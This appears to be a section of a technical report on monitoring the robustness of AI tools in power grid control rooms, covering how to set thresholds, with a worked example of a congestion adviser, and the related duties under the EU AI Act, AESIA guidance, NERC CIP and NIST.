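AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols*, the summary of the project's deliverable D4.1, provides for two validation campaigns. The deliverables that CORDIS lists do not include the campaigns' results. In slides for LF Energy in February 2026, the project's coordinator, Ricardo Bessa, gave April 2026 as the planned date for integrating the software components at RTE. The project runs until March 2027.

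## Thresholds, responses and legal duties

An operator that has measured a decline in robustness still has to decide what to do about it. In future work, Tjhay and colleagues want to set thresholds for their indicators with the decision-maker and use them to judge whether an AI is safe to operate. Until then, an operator that uses the indicators has to choose its own thresholds, which will differ between grids because the same mistake does more harm on a heavily loaded one.

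### From an indicator to a decision

A threshold is the indicator value that requires a specified response. Most systems need at least two. At the warning level, someone investigates while the system stays in use. At the action level, the operator restricts or withdraws it. An operator with only an action level would not learn of a decline until it already had to restrict or withdraw the system.

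A rule also needs a minimum duration, so that one odd reading does not trigger a response. The operator can wait for confirmation only while the fallback still has time to work. If an overloaded line will trip in 20 minutes and the fallback takes 12 minutes to produce and carry out an action, the operator can wait 8 minutes. With a reading every five minutes, that allows only one confirming reading.

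Waiting for the AI to recover by itself is seldom realistic. In simulations by Tjhay and colleagues, the agent's reward under random measurement faults took 36 to 40 hours on average to reach its lowest point, then another 33 to 44 hours to peak.

Each level needs a named owner. A model engineer can handle warnings during office hours, but the action level needs someone in the control room with the authority to switch the tool off at any hour. AESIA recommends that a system alert the people responsible and shut down automatically if nobody responds within a time considered safe. A tool that advises on congestion could then shut down during a storm, when the dispatcher most needs help. The shutdown is safe only if the dispatcher is clearly notified and has an alternative to use.

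When a model's requirements no longer fit the operating situation, the operator may decide to stop using it. A fallback must be ready so that operation can continue, according to *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Netzleittechnik* (Stiasny, Mirz and colleagues, 2025), a study by a task force of the German engineering association VDE. Other industries use the same idea. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026), a review of AI in telecommunications, describes the Simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller with a simpler one that takes over when the system detects unsafe behaviour.

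For a congestion adviser, the fallback could be the previous version, a list of proven switching actions, or manual simulation by the dispatcher. It must not share the fault that caused the withdrawal. If a faulty meter reads zero, the previous version receives the same zero and may give the same bad advice. Manual simulation also fails if it starts from the same faulty state estimate, so the dispatcher needs to know which readings are suspect.

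### Three ways to set a threshold

A hypothetical adviser makes 1,200 recommendations a year. A recommendation counts as harmful if, in replay, it raises the highest N-1 loading by more than 2 percentage points (the simulator's margin of error) compared with doing nothing. Before deployment, the adviser made a harmful recommendation in 10 of 500 archived cases, a baseline rate of 2 per cent.

#### A fixed percentage below the baseline

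The operator could act when performance is 20 per cent worse than the baseline. For the adviser, that means a harmful rate of 2.4 per cent. For the load forecaster with a baseline error of 2.8 MW, it means an error of 3.36 MW.

The objection to a 20 per cent threshold is that it has no connection to harm. A lightly loaded grid might tolerate a much larger decline, while even a smaller one might be too much for a stressed grid. A 20 per cent decline can also be impossible to measure. If the rate of harmful recommendations rises from 2 to 2.4 per cent, the average number in every 100 rises from 2 to 2.4, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size.

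The method needs no agreement about risk and no model of the grid. The operator can apply it from the first day, and an auditor can check it. The method therefore suits a warning level, where a false alarm takes up only some of an engineer's time. The operator should still adjust the live score for operating conditions, or a stormy month alone will trigger the warning.

#### The point where a reference method does better

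An operator has little reason to keep an AI that performs worse than its fallback. Stiasny and colleagues recommend benchmarking a new AI method against the classical method where the task already has a workable solution, and the operator can continue that comparison after deployment.

But the forecaster may not reach this limit until long after the operator's reserves have become inadequate. If the forecaster has an error of 2.8 MW and the reference, which repeats last week's load, has an error of 7.0 MW, the forecaster's error could grow to two and a half times its original size before the reference did better. A stronger reference, such as the forecast the operator used before it bought the AI, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

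An adviser has to be compared with the reference on benefit, such as the average reduction in the highest line loading, as well as on the harmful rate. By the definition above, doing nothing is never harmful, so it would beat every adviser on the harmful rate alone. An adviser may still do worse than the reference in quiet weeks and far better in difficult ones, so the operator should compare them over a period that includes both before withdrawing the adviser for doing worse than the reference.

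#### A limit derived from tolerable grid risk

The operator can also start from the harm it is willing to accept. Suppose dispatchers stop 80 per cent of harmful recommendations, so 20 per cent reach the grid. Suppose one in 1,000 of those leads to an outage, and an outage costs customers 500 MWh on average. With r as the harmful rate, the expected energy not supplied each year is

1,200 × r × 0.2 × 0.001 × 500 = 120 × r MWh.

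If the operator tolerates 6 MWh a year from this source, r must stay below 6 / 120 = 5 per cent.

Several of these inputs are guesses, and the limit depends heavily on them. If one in 300 harmful actions led to an outage, the limit would be 1.5 per cent. The adviser's baseline of 2 per cent would already exceed that, so the operator should never have approved the adviser. If dispatchers under pressure stopped only 40 per cent of harmful recommendations, the limit would fall from 5 to about 1.7 per cent.

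A fixed percentage depends on the same unknown facts without showing them. When the calculation is written down, engineers can dispute each number, replace guesses with evidence and see which numbers matter. An operator that can't narrow the range should set its action level near the cautious end.

An average also gives too little weight to rare disasters. Stiasny and colleagues suggest that if an AI error cuts supply in a very small low-voltage area, the operator can regard it much like a cable damaged by an excavator, provided it can restore supply within a limited time. The comparison would not hold for a transmission grid, where one mistake could start a cascade of failures. Severe single errors therefore need a separate rule that applies regardless of the average.

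Tolerable risk is the strongest candidate of the three methods for setting the action level, because it is the only one based on harm. A change from the baseline can trigger a warning. If the fallback is better than the AI system, that is a reason to withdraw the system even while its risk stays within the tolerable limit.

### A rule for a congestion adviser

With about 100 recommendations a month and a risk limit of 5 per cent, the operator might write the following rule.

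| Level | Trigger | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 4 harmful recommendations in the last 100 | Model engineer | Start diagnosis within one working day |
| Action | 6 harmful recommendations in the last 100 | Shift supervisor | Restrict, roll back or withdraw |
| Severe error | 1 recommendation that would overload a line with all components in service | Shift supervisor | Stop advice for that part of the grid at once |

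The thresholds use a count over 100 recommendations instead of a minimum duration, and no minimum duration applies to a severe error. An adviser still at its baseline of 2 per cent would reach the action level by chance in about 1.5 per cent of separate blocks of 100 recommendations. An adviser at 8 per cent would reach it in 82 per cent of blocks, but one exactly at the risk limit would do so in only 38 per cent. Diagnosis at the warning level therefore has to detect many of the moderate declines.

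The count includes harmful recommendations that the dispatcher rejected. They caused no damage, but the adviser still made them.

#### Diagnosis

Suppose the count reaches four in October. The engineer first checks that the simulator can reproduce the recorded grid state in each of the four cases. An outdated line limit in the simulator could make sound advice look harmful.

Next, the engineer reruns the same version of the adviser on corrected inputs. If the harmful advice disappears, the cause is a data fault. If it remains, the engineer runs the original 500 test cases on the installed software. A result that differs from the recorded baseline points to a changed setting or a software fault. If the result matches, the adviser works as it did before, and the engineer has to look for a change in the grid.

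Here the inputs are correct and the old test result matches. Two more harmful recommendations then bring the count to six, the action level. Sorting the last 100 recommendations by location gives the answer:

- At two substations near a line that entered service in September, 5 of 20 recommendations were harmful, or 25 per cent.
- In the rest of the grid, 1 of 80 was harmful, or about 1 per cent.

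#### Restriction, rollback or withdrawal

In this case the shift supervisor can restrict the adviser. The adviser then stops giving advice on the two substations, where dispatchers go back to manual simulation, but still gives advice elsewhere. The software has to enforce the restriction, because a dispatcher in a hurry may forget a written instruction to ignore part of the screen.

Rollback is the right response when an update caused the decline, which the operator can check by running both versions on the same recent cases. The older version must also still work with the current data format and grid model. Rollback would not help with the new line, because the previous version was not trained on data that included it either.

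Withdrawal is appropriate if harmful advice occurs throughout the grid, or if the adviser has reached the action level and nobody can find the cause. The operator should keep a withdrawn adviser in shadow operation. Otherwise it will collect no evidence on whether the adviser has improved.

#### Evidence for a return to service

The restriction must stay in place until the adviser, retrained with the new line in its grid model, has passed two sets of tests. The first repeats the original tests that are still relevant, to check that retraining has not made its advice worse elsewhere. The second checks that it works at the two substations.

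If the new version makes 59 independent recommendations there and none is harmful, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that its harmful rate is below 5 per cent. If one is harmful, the number needed rises to 93. At 20 recommendations a month, collecting 59 would take three months in shadow operation. Simulated cases with the new line could shorten this if they resemble the situations in which dispatchers ask for advice.

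The limit for readmitting the adviser should also be stricter than the limit for withdrawing it. If the operator withdrew the adviser at six harmful recommendations in 100 and readmitted it at five, it could be switched off and on every few weeks by chance alone. A sensible intermediate step is to readmit the adviser at the two substations but run a full power-flow simulation of every recommendation before the dispatcher sees it.

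The test requirements must change too. Stiasny and colleagues warn that adapting a model to one exceptional case is not enough, because the criteria that failed to catch the problem stay the same. The operator in this example should require a test on the new topology before any new line enters service. Otherwise, the next line could cause the same failure.

### The staged process for grid control

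In *Towards Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Grid Control*, a paper for the 2026 CIGRE session, Vogt, Brosinsky and colleagues (2026) place such decisions in a wider process with three stages: requirement specification, offline development and supervised online operation. Criteria determine whether a system may move from one stage to the next.

The VDE study, which shares several authors with the CIGRE paper, describes a closely related process in more detail. Its conditions, arranged by the CIGRE paper's three stages, are roughly as follows.

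| Decision | Condition for going ahead | If the condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| From specification to development | The requirements name the metric, the value to reach, and the data and physical models for the test, and take account of the likelihood and consequences of errors | Rewrite the requirements |
| From development to supervised operation | The model meets every requirement, and its parameters are then frozen | Improve the model, or change the requirements if the risk assessment allows it |
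| Continued operation | The requirements still fit the actual operating conditions | Decide whether to keep using the model, with a fallback ready |

Stiasny and colleagues regard the specification as the hardest part. A requirement can stop an adviser from being used only if the adviser can fail a test of it, as with "no more than 5 per cent harmful recommendations in replay, on these 500 cases". A requirement that the adviser be "transparent" is too vague to test.

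The process permits a change to the requirements only if the change agrees with the risk assessment. A team whose model reaches 6 per cent would therefore have to show that 7 per cent is tolerable before raising the limit to that level.

Both documents use protection settings as their case study. Protection devices disconnect faulty equipment, and their settings determine how quickly and at what current they do so. In the VDE version, an optimisation algorithm proposes the settings. It is partly random, so two runs may propose different settings. The algorithm is still acceptable because engineers simulate faults across the grid and check whether every device responds correctly before anyone installs the settings.

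The example is favourable to AI because there is time to check every output. A congestion adviser is a harder case, but a power-flow simulation can still test many of its recommendations before the dispatcher acts. Nobody can check a load forecast this way because the load has not yet occurred, so a forecasting model depends much more on monitoring after deployment.

The case study illustrates the process but does not show that the process prevents failures in a control room. Readiness is an open question in CIGRE's own discussion material. In *Special Report for SC D2*, Villasanti, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked participants at the August session how utilities can tell which AI tools are ready when technical maturity alone is not enough. They also asked how to validate and maintain AI monitoring tools in real control rooms as data problems change over time.

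### When grid AI counts as high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists these systems, including AI intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity, water, gas or heating, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure.

Researchers disagree about how much grid AI this covers. Pelekis, Karakolis and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the energy sector*, argue that most AI for power systems can count as high-risk because the power system is critical infrastructure. They wrote before the European Parliament had voted on the final text, and their argument omits the condition that the AI be a safety component. Stiasny and colleagues consider it unclear whether every use of AI in critical infrastructure is high-risk.

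Under the Act, a component is a safety component if its failure endangers people or property. An AI system whose bad advice could start a cascading failure plausibly meets this definition, and Tjhay and colleagues treat congestion management as a high-risk task. A model that forecasts electricity prices for a trading desk probably does not meet it. The status of a load-forecasting model is less clear, and may depend on whether dispatchers use its forecasts to prevent overloads.

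The 2024 text also exempts some listed systems that do not materially influence a decision, such as those that only prepare material for an assessment. A congestion adviser could hardly qualify for this exemption, since it is meant to influence what the dispatcher does.

It may also be unclear whether a tool counts as AI under the Act. Stiasny and colleagues complain that the Act's definition is so broad that it covers much European software that uses no new AI methods. This matters for tools such as TenneT's GridOptions, which searches topologies without a trained model.

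#### The dates after the Omnibus

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed duties under the AI Act. It took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline of 2 August, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, lists critical infrastructure among the areas with the new date.

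The start date for monitoring and incident reports is less certain. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Those sections include the classification rules and Articles 15 and 26, but Articles 72 and 73, which cover monitoring and incident reports, are in a later chapter. Digital Policy Alert lists 2 August 2026 as the starting date of Articles 72 and 73 for AI in certain regulated products, which does not establish the date for grid AI. Because the rule that makes a grid system high-risk does not apply until December 2027, the duties that depend on it probably do not either. This is an inference from the Act's structure, and an operator should have a lawyer confirm it.

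The 2024 text exempts systems already in service when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. An operator that retrains or extends an older tool may therefore lose the exemption.

### What the AI Act requires

The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, who develops the system or has it developed, and the *deployer*, who uses it. A grid operator that builds a tool and puts it into service under its own name is both.

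Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life, but it sets no numerical threshold. The provider must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, so the deployer can compare live results with a declared figure. That figure may come from another grid, however, so the deployer still needs a baseline from its own data.

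The article also covers faults, feedback loops and attacks, including inputs designed to make a model fail. Tests with random measurement faults and a learned adversary therefore produce relevant evidence, though the Act does not specify a test that systems must pass. The provision on feedback loops covers systems that continue to learn after they enter service. AESIA counts scheduled updates from newly collected data as continued learning. On that reading, the provision would apply to a congestion forecaster that the operator regularly retrains on curtailed loads.

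**Article 26** of the 2024 text requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor its operation. They must also ensure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authority and suspend use. An operator can safely suspend a control-room tool only if it has prepared a fallback.

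Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for measuring degradation, because comparing two winters requires more than a year of records.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to monitor the system after it enters the market. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act · Article 72* describes this as actively collecting and reviewing data from real operation and using the findings in risk management, so the provider can't just wait for complaints. But much of the evidence, such as replay results and rejected recommendations, belongs to the grid operator, so the contract should specify what the operator will share.

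The provider also needs a written monitoring plan. The 2024 Act required the Commission to adopt a template for it by 2 February 2026. In its later Omnibus proposal, the Commission proposed removing the requirement for a harmonised plan so that providers would have more flexibility. A provider should check the adopted wording of Article 72 and start its plan without waiting for a template.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. The 2024 text generally allows up to 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but only two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Operators usually restore supply within hours or days, so it is unclear when a blackout counts as "irreversible", and an operator should prepare for the shorter deadline.

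Two days is little time to find out whether the AI contributed, and the operator can do so only if it already stores the inputs, the recommendation, the dispatcher's action and the software version for every decision. Under the Act, the provider must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation. An operator should therefore save an exact copy of the failed version and its data before rolling back an adviser after an incident.

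An internal action level should be set far below the threshold for a reportable incident. In the example above, six harmful recommendations led to a restriction, whether or not any of them caused an outage.

### The European standard and the Spanish guide

Article 15 does not define "appropriate", so its meaning will depend largely on technical standards. The most relevant is prEN 18229-2, a draft European standard on accuracy and robustness. On 10 December 2025, AESIA described it as still under development and said it expects it to become the main standard for assessing both once adopted. A general standard is unlikely to specify how many harmful switching recommendations a particular grid can tolerate, so an operator will still need its own risk calculation.

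The Act also requires the Commission to work with metrology institutes and others to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. VSL and its partners in the GridData project are developing such methods for congestion forecasting.

AESIA's guide to robustness offers practical advice in the meantime. It is not legally binding, and AESIA planned to revise it after the Omnibus. Its advice on monitoring includes the following points:

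- The provider documents a limit for each robustness metric and gives the deployer the means to observe and report any breach in a form that the provider can reproduce.
- The deployer trains its staff to read the monitoring dashboards and to recognise degradation.
- Both can trace each problem through a record of its cause, the repair, whether the repair is temporary or permanent, and whether it worked.
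- The provider tests the system on the same hardware that it will use in operation, or sets separate requirements for each environment.

Hardware matters when a congestion adviser must answer within five minutes. A model that takes 40 seconds on the developer's machine but six minutes on the control room's server is too slow to use, even though it gives the same recommendations on both.

AESIA also wants feedback to distinguish a user's mistake from a system that is too inflexible for the user's needs or makes false assumptions about the user. If dispatchers ignore an AI adviser because it suggests actions that maintenance crews have made impossible, retraining the dispatchers won't help.

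In its guide, AESIA advises a provider that cannot restore a guaranteed level of performance to update the documentation and notify the deployers. This is honest, but it also makes the lower level the new official standard. The operator should therefore keep the original baseline and decide for itself whether the lower performance is still within its risk limit.

### Guidance in North America

North America has no single equivalent of the AI Act. The closest binding rules for grid operators are the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, a set of cybersecurity standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) considers them directly relevant to AI-enabled security functions that influence grid operations, because they cover configuration management, access control, logging,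 recovery and change control.

The CIP standards use "baseline" differently. Their baseline configuration is a record of the software, open ports and security patches on a system, and utilities must authorise changes to it. The record would reveal an unapproved model update but not drift, because a model can lose accuracy while every file on the server stays the same.

The standards also apply only to some systems. NERC's definition of a covered cyber asset centres on equipment whose failure or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes. An advisory tool that dispatchers consult every five minutes during congestion might qualify, while a day-ahead forecasting tool probably would not, even though its errors can be costly.

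For trustworthy AI, the technical report recommends threshold validation, drift detection, controlled retraining and a record of where the data came from, in addition to cybersecurity. These are only recommendations, and a utility could comply with the CIP standards without setting a performance threshold for its AI.

The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers more of these issues but is voluntary. It recommends that organisations monitor AI systems in operation and assign responsibility for overriding or deactivating any whose performance no longer fits its intended use. Like Article 15, it lets organisations set the numerical limits. A utility could use the same rule for its congestion adviser in Europe and North America, but its duties to suspend use and report an incident would differ.
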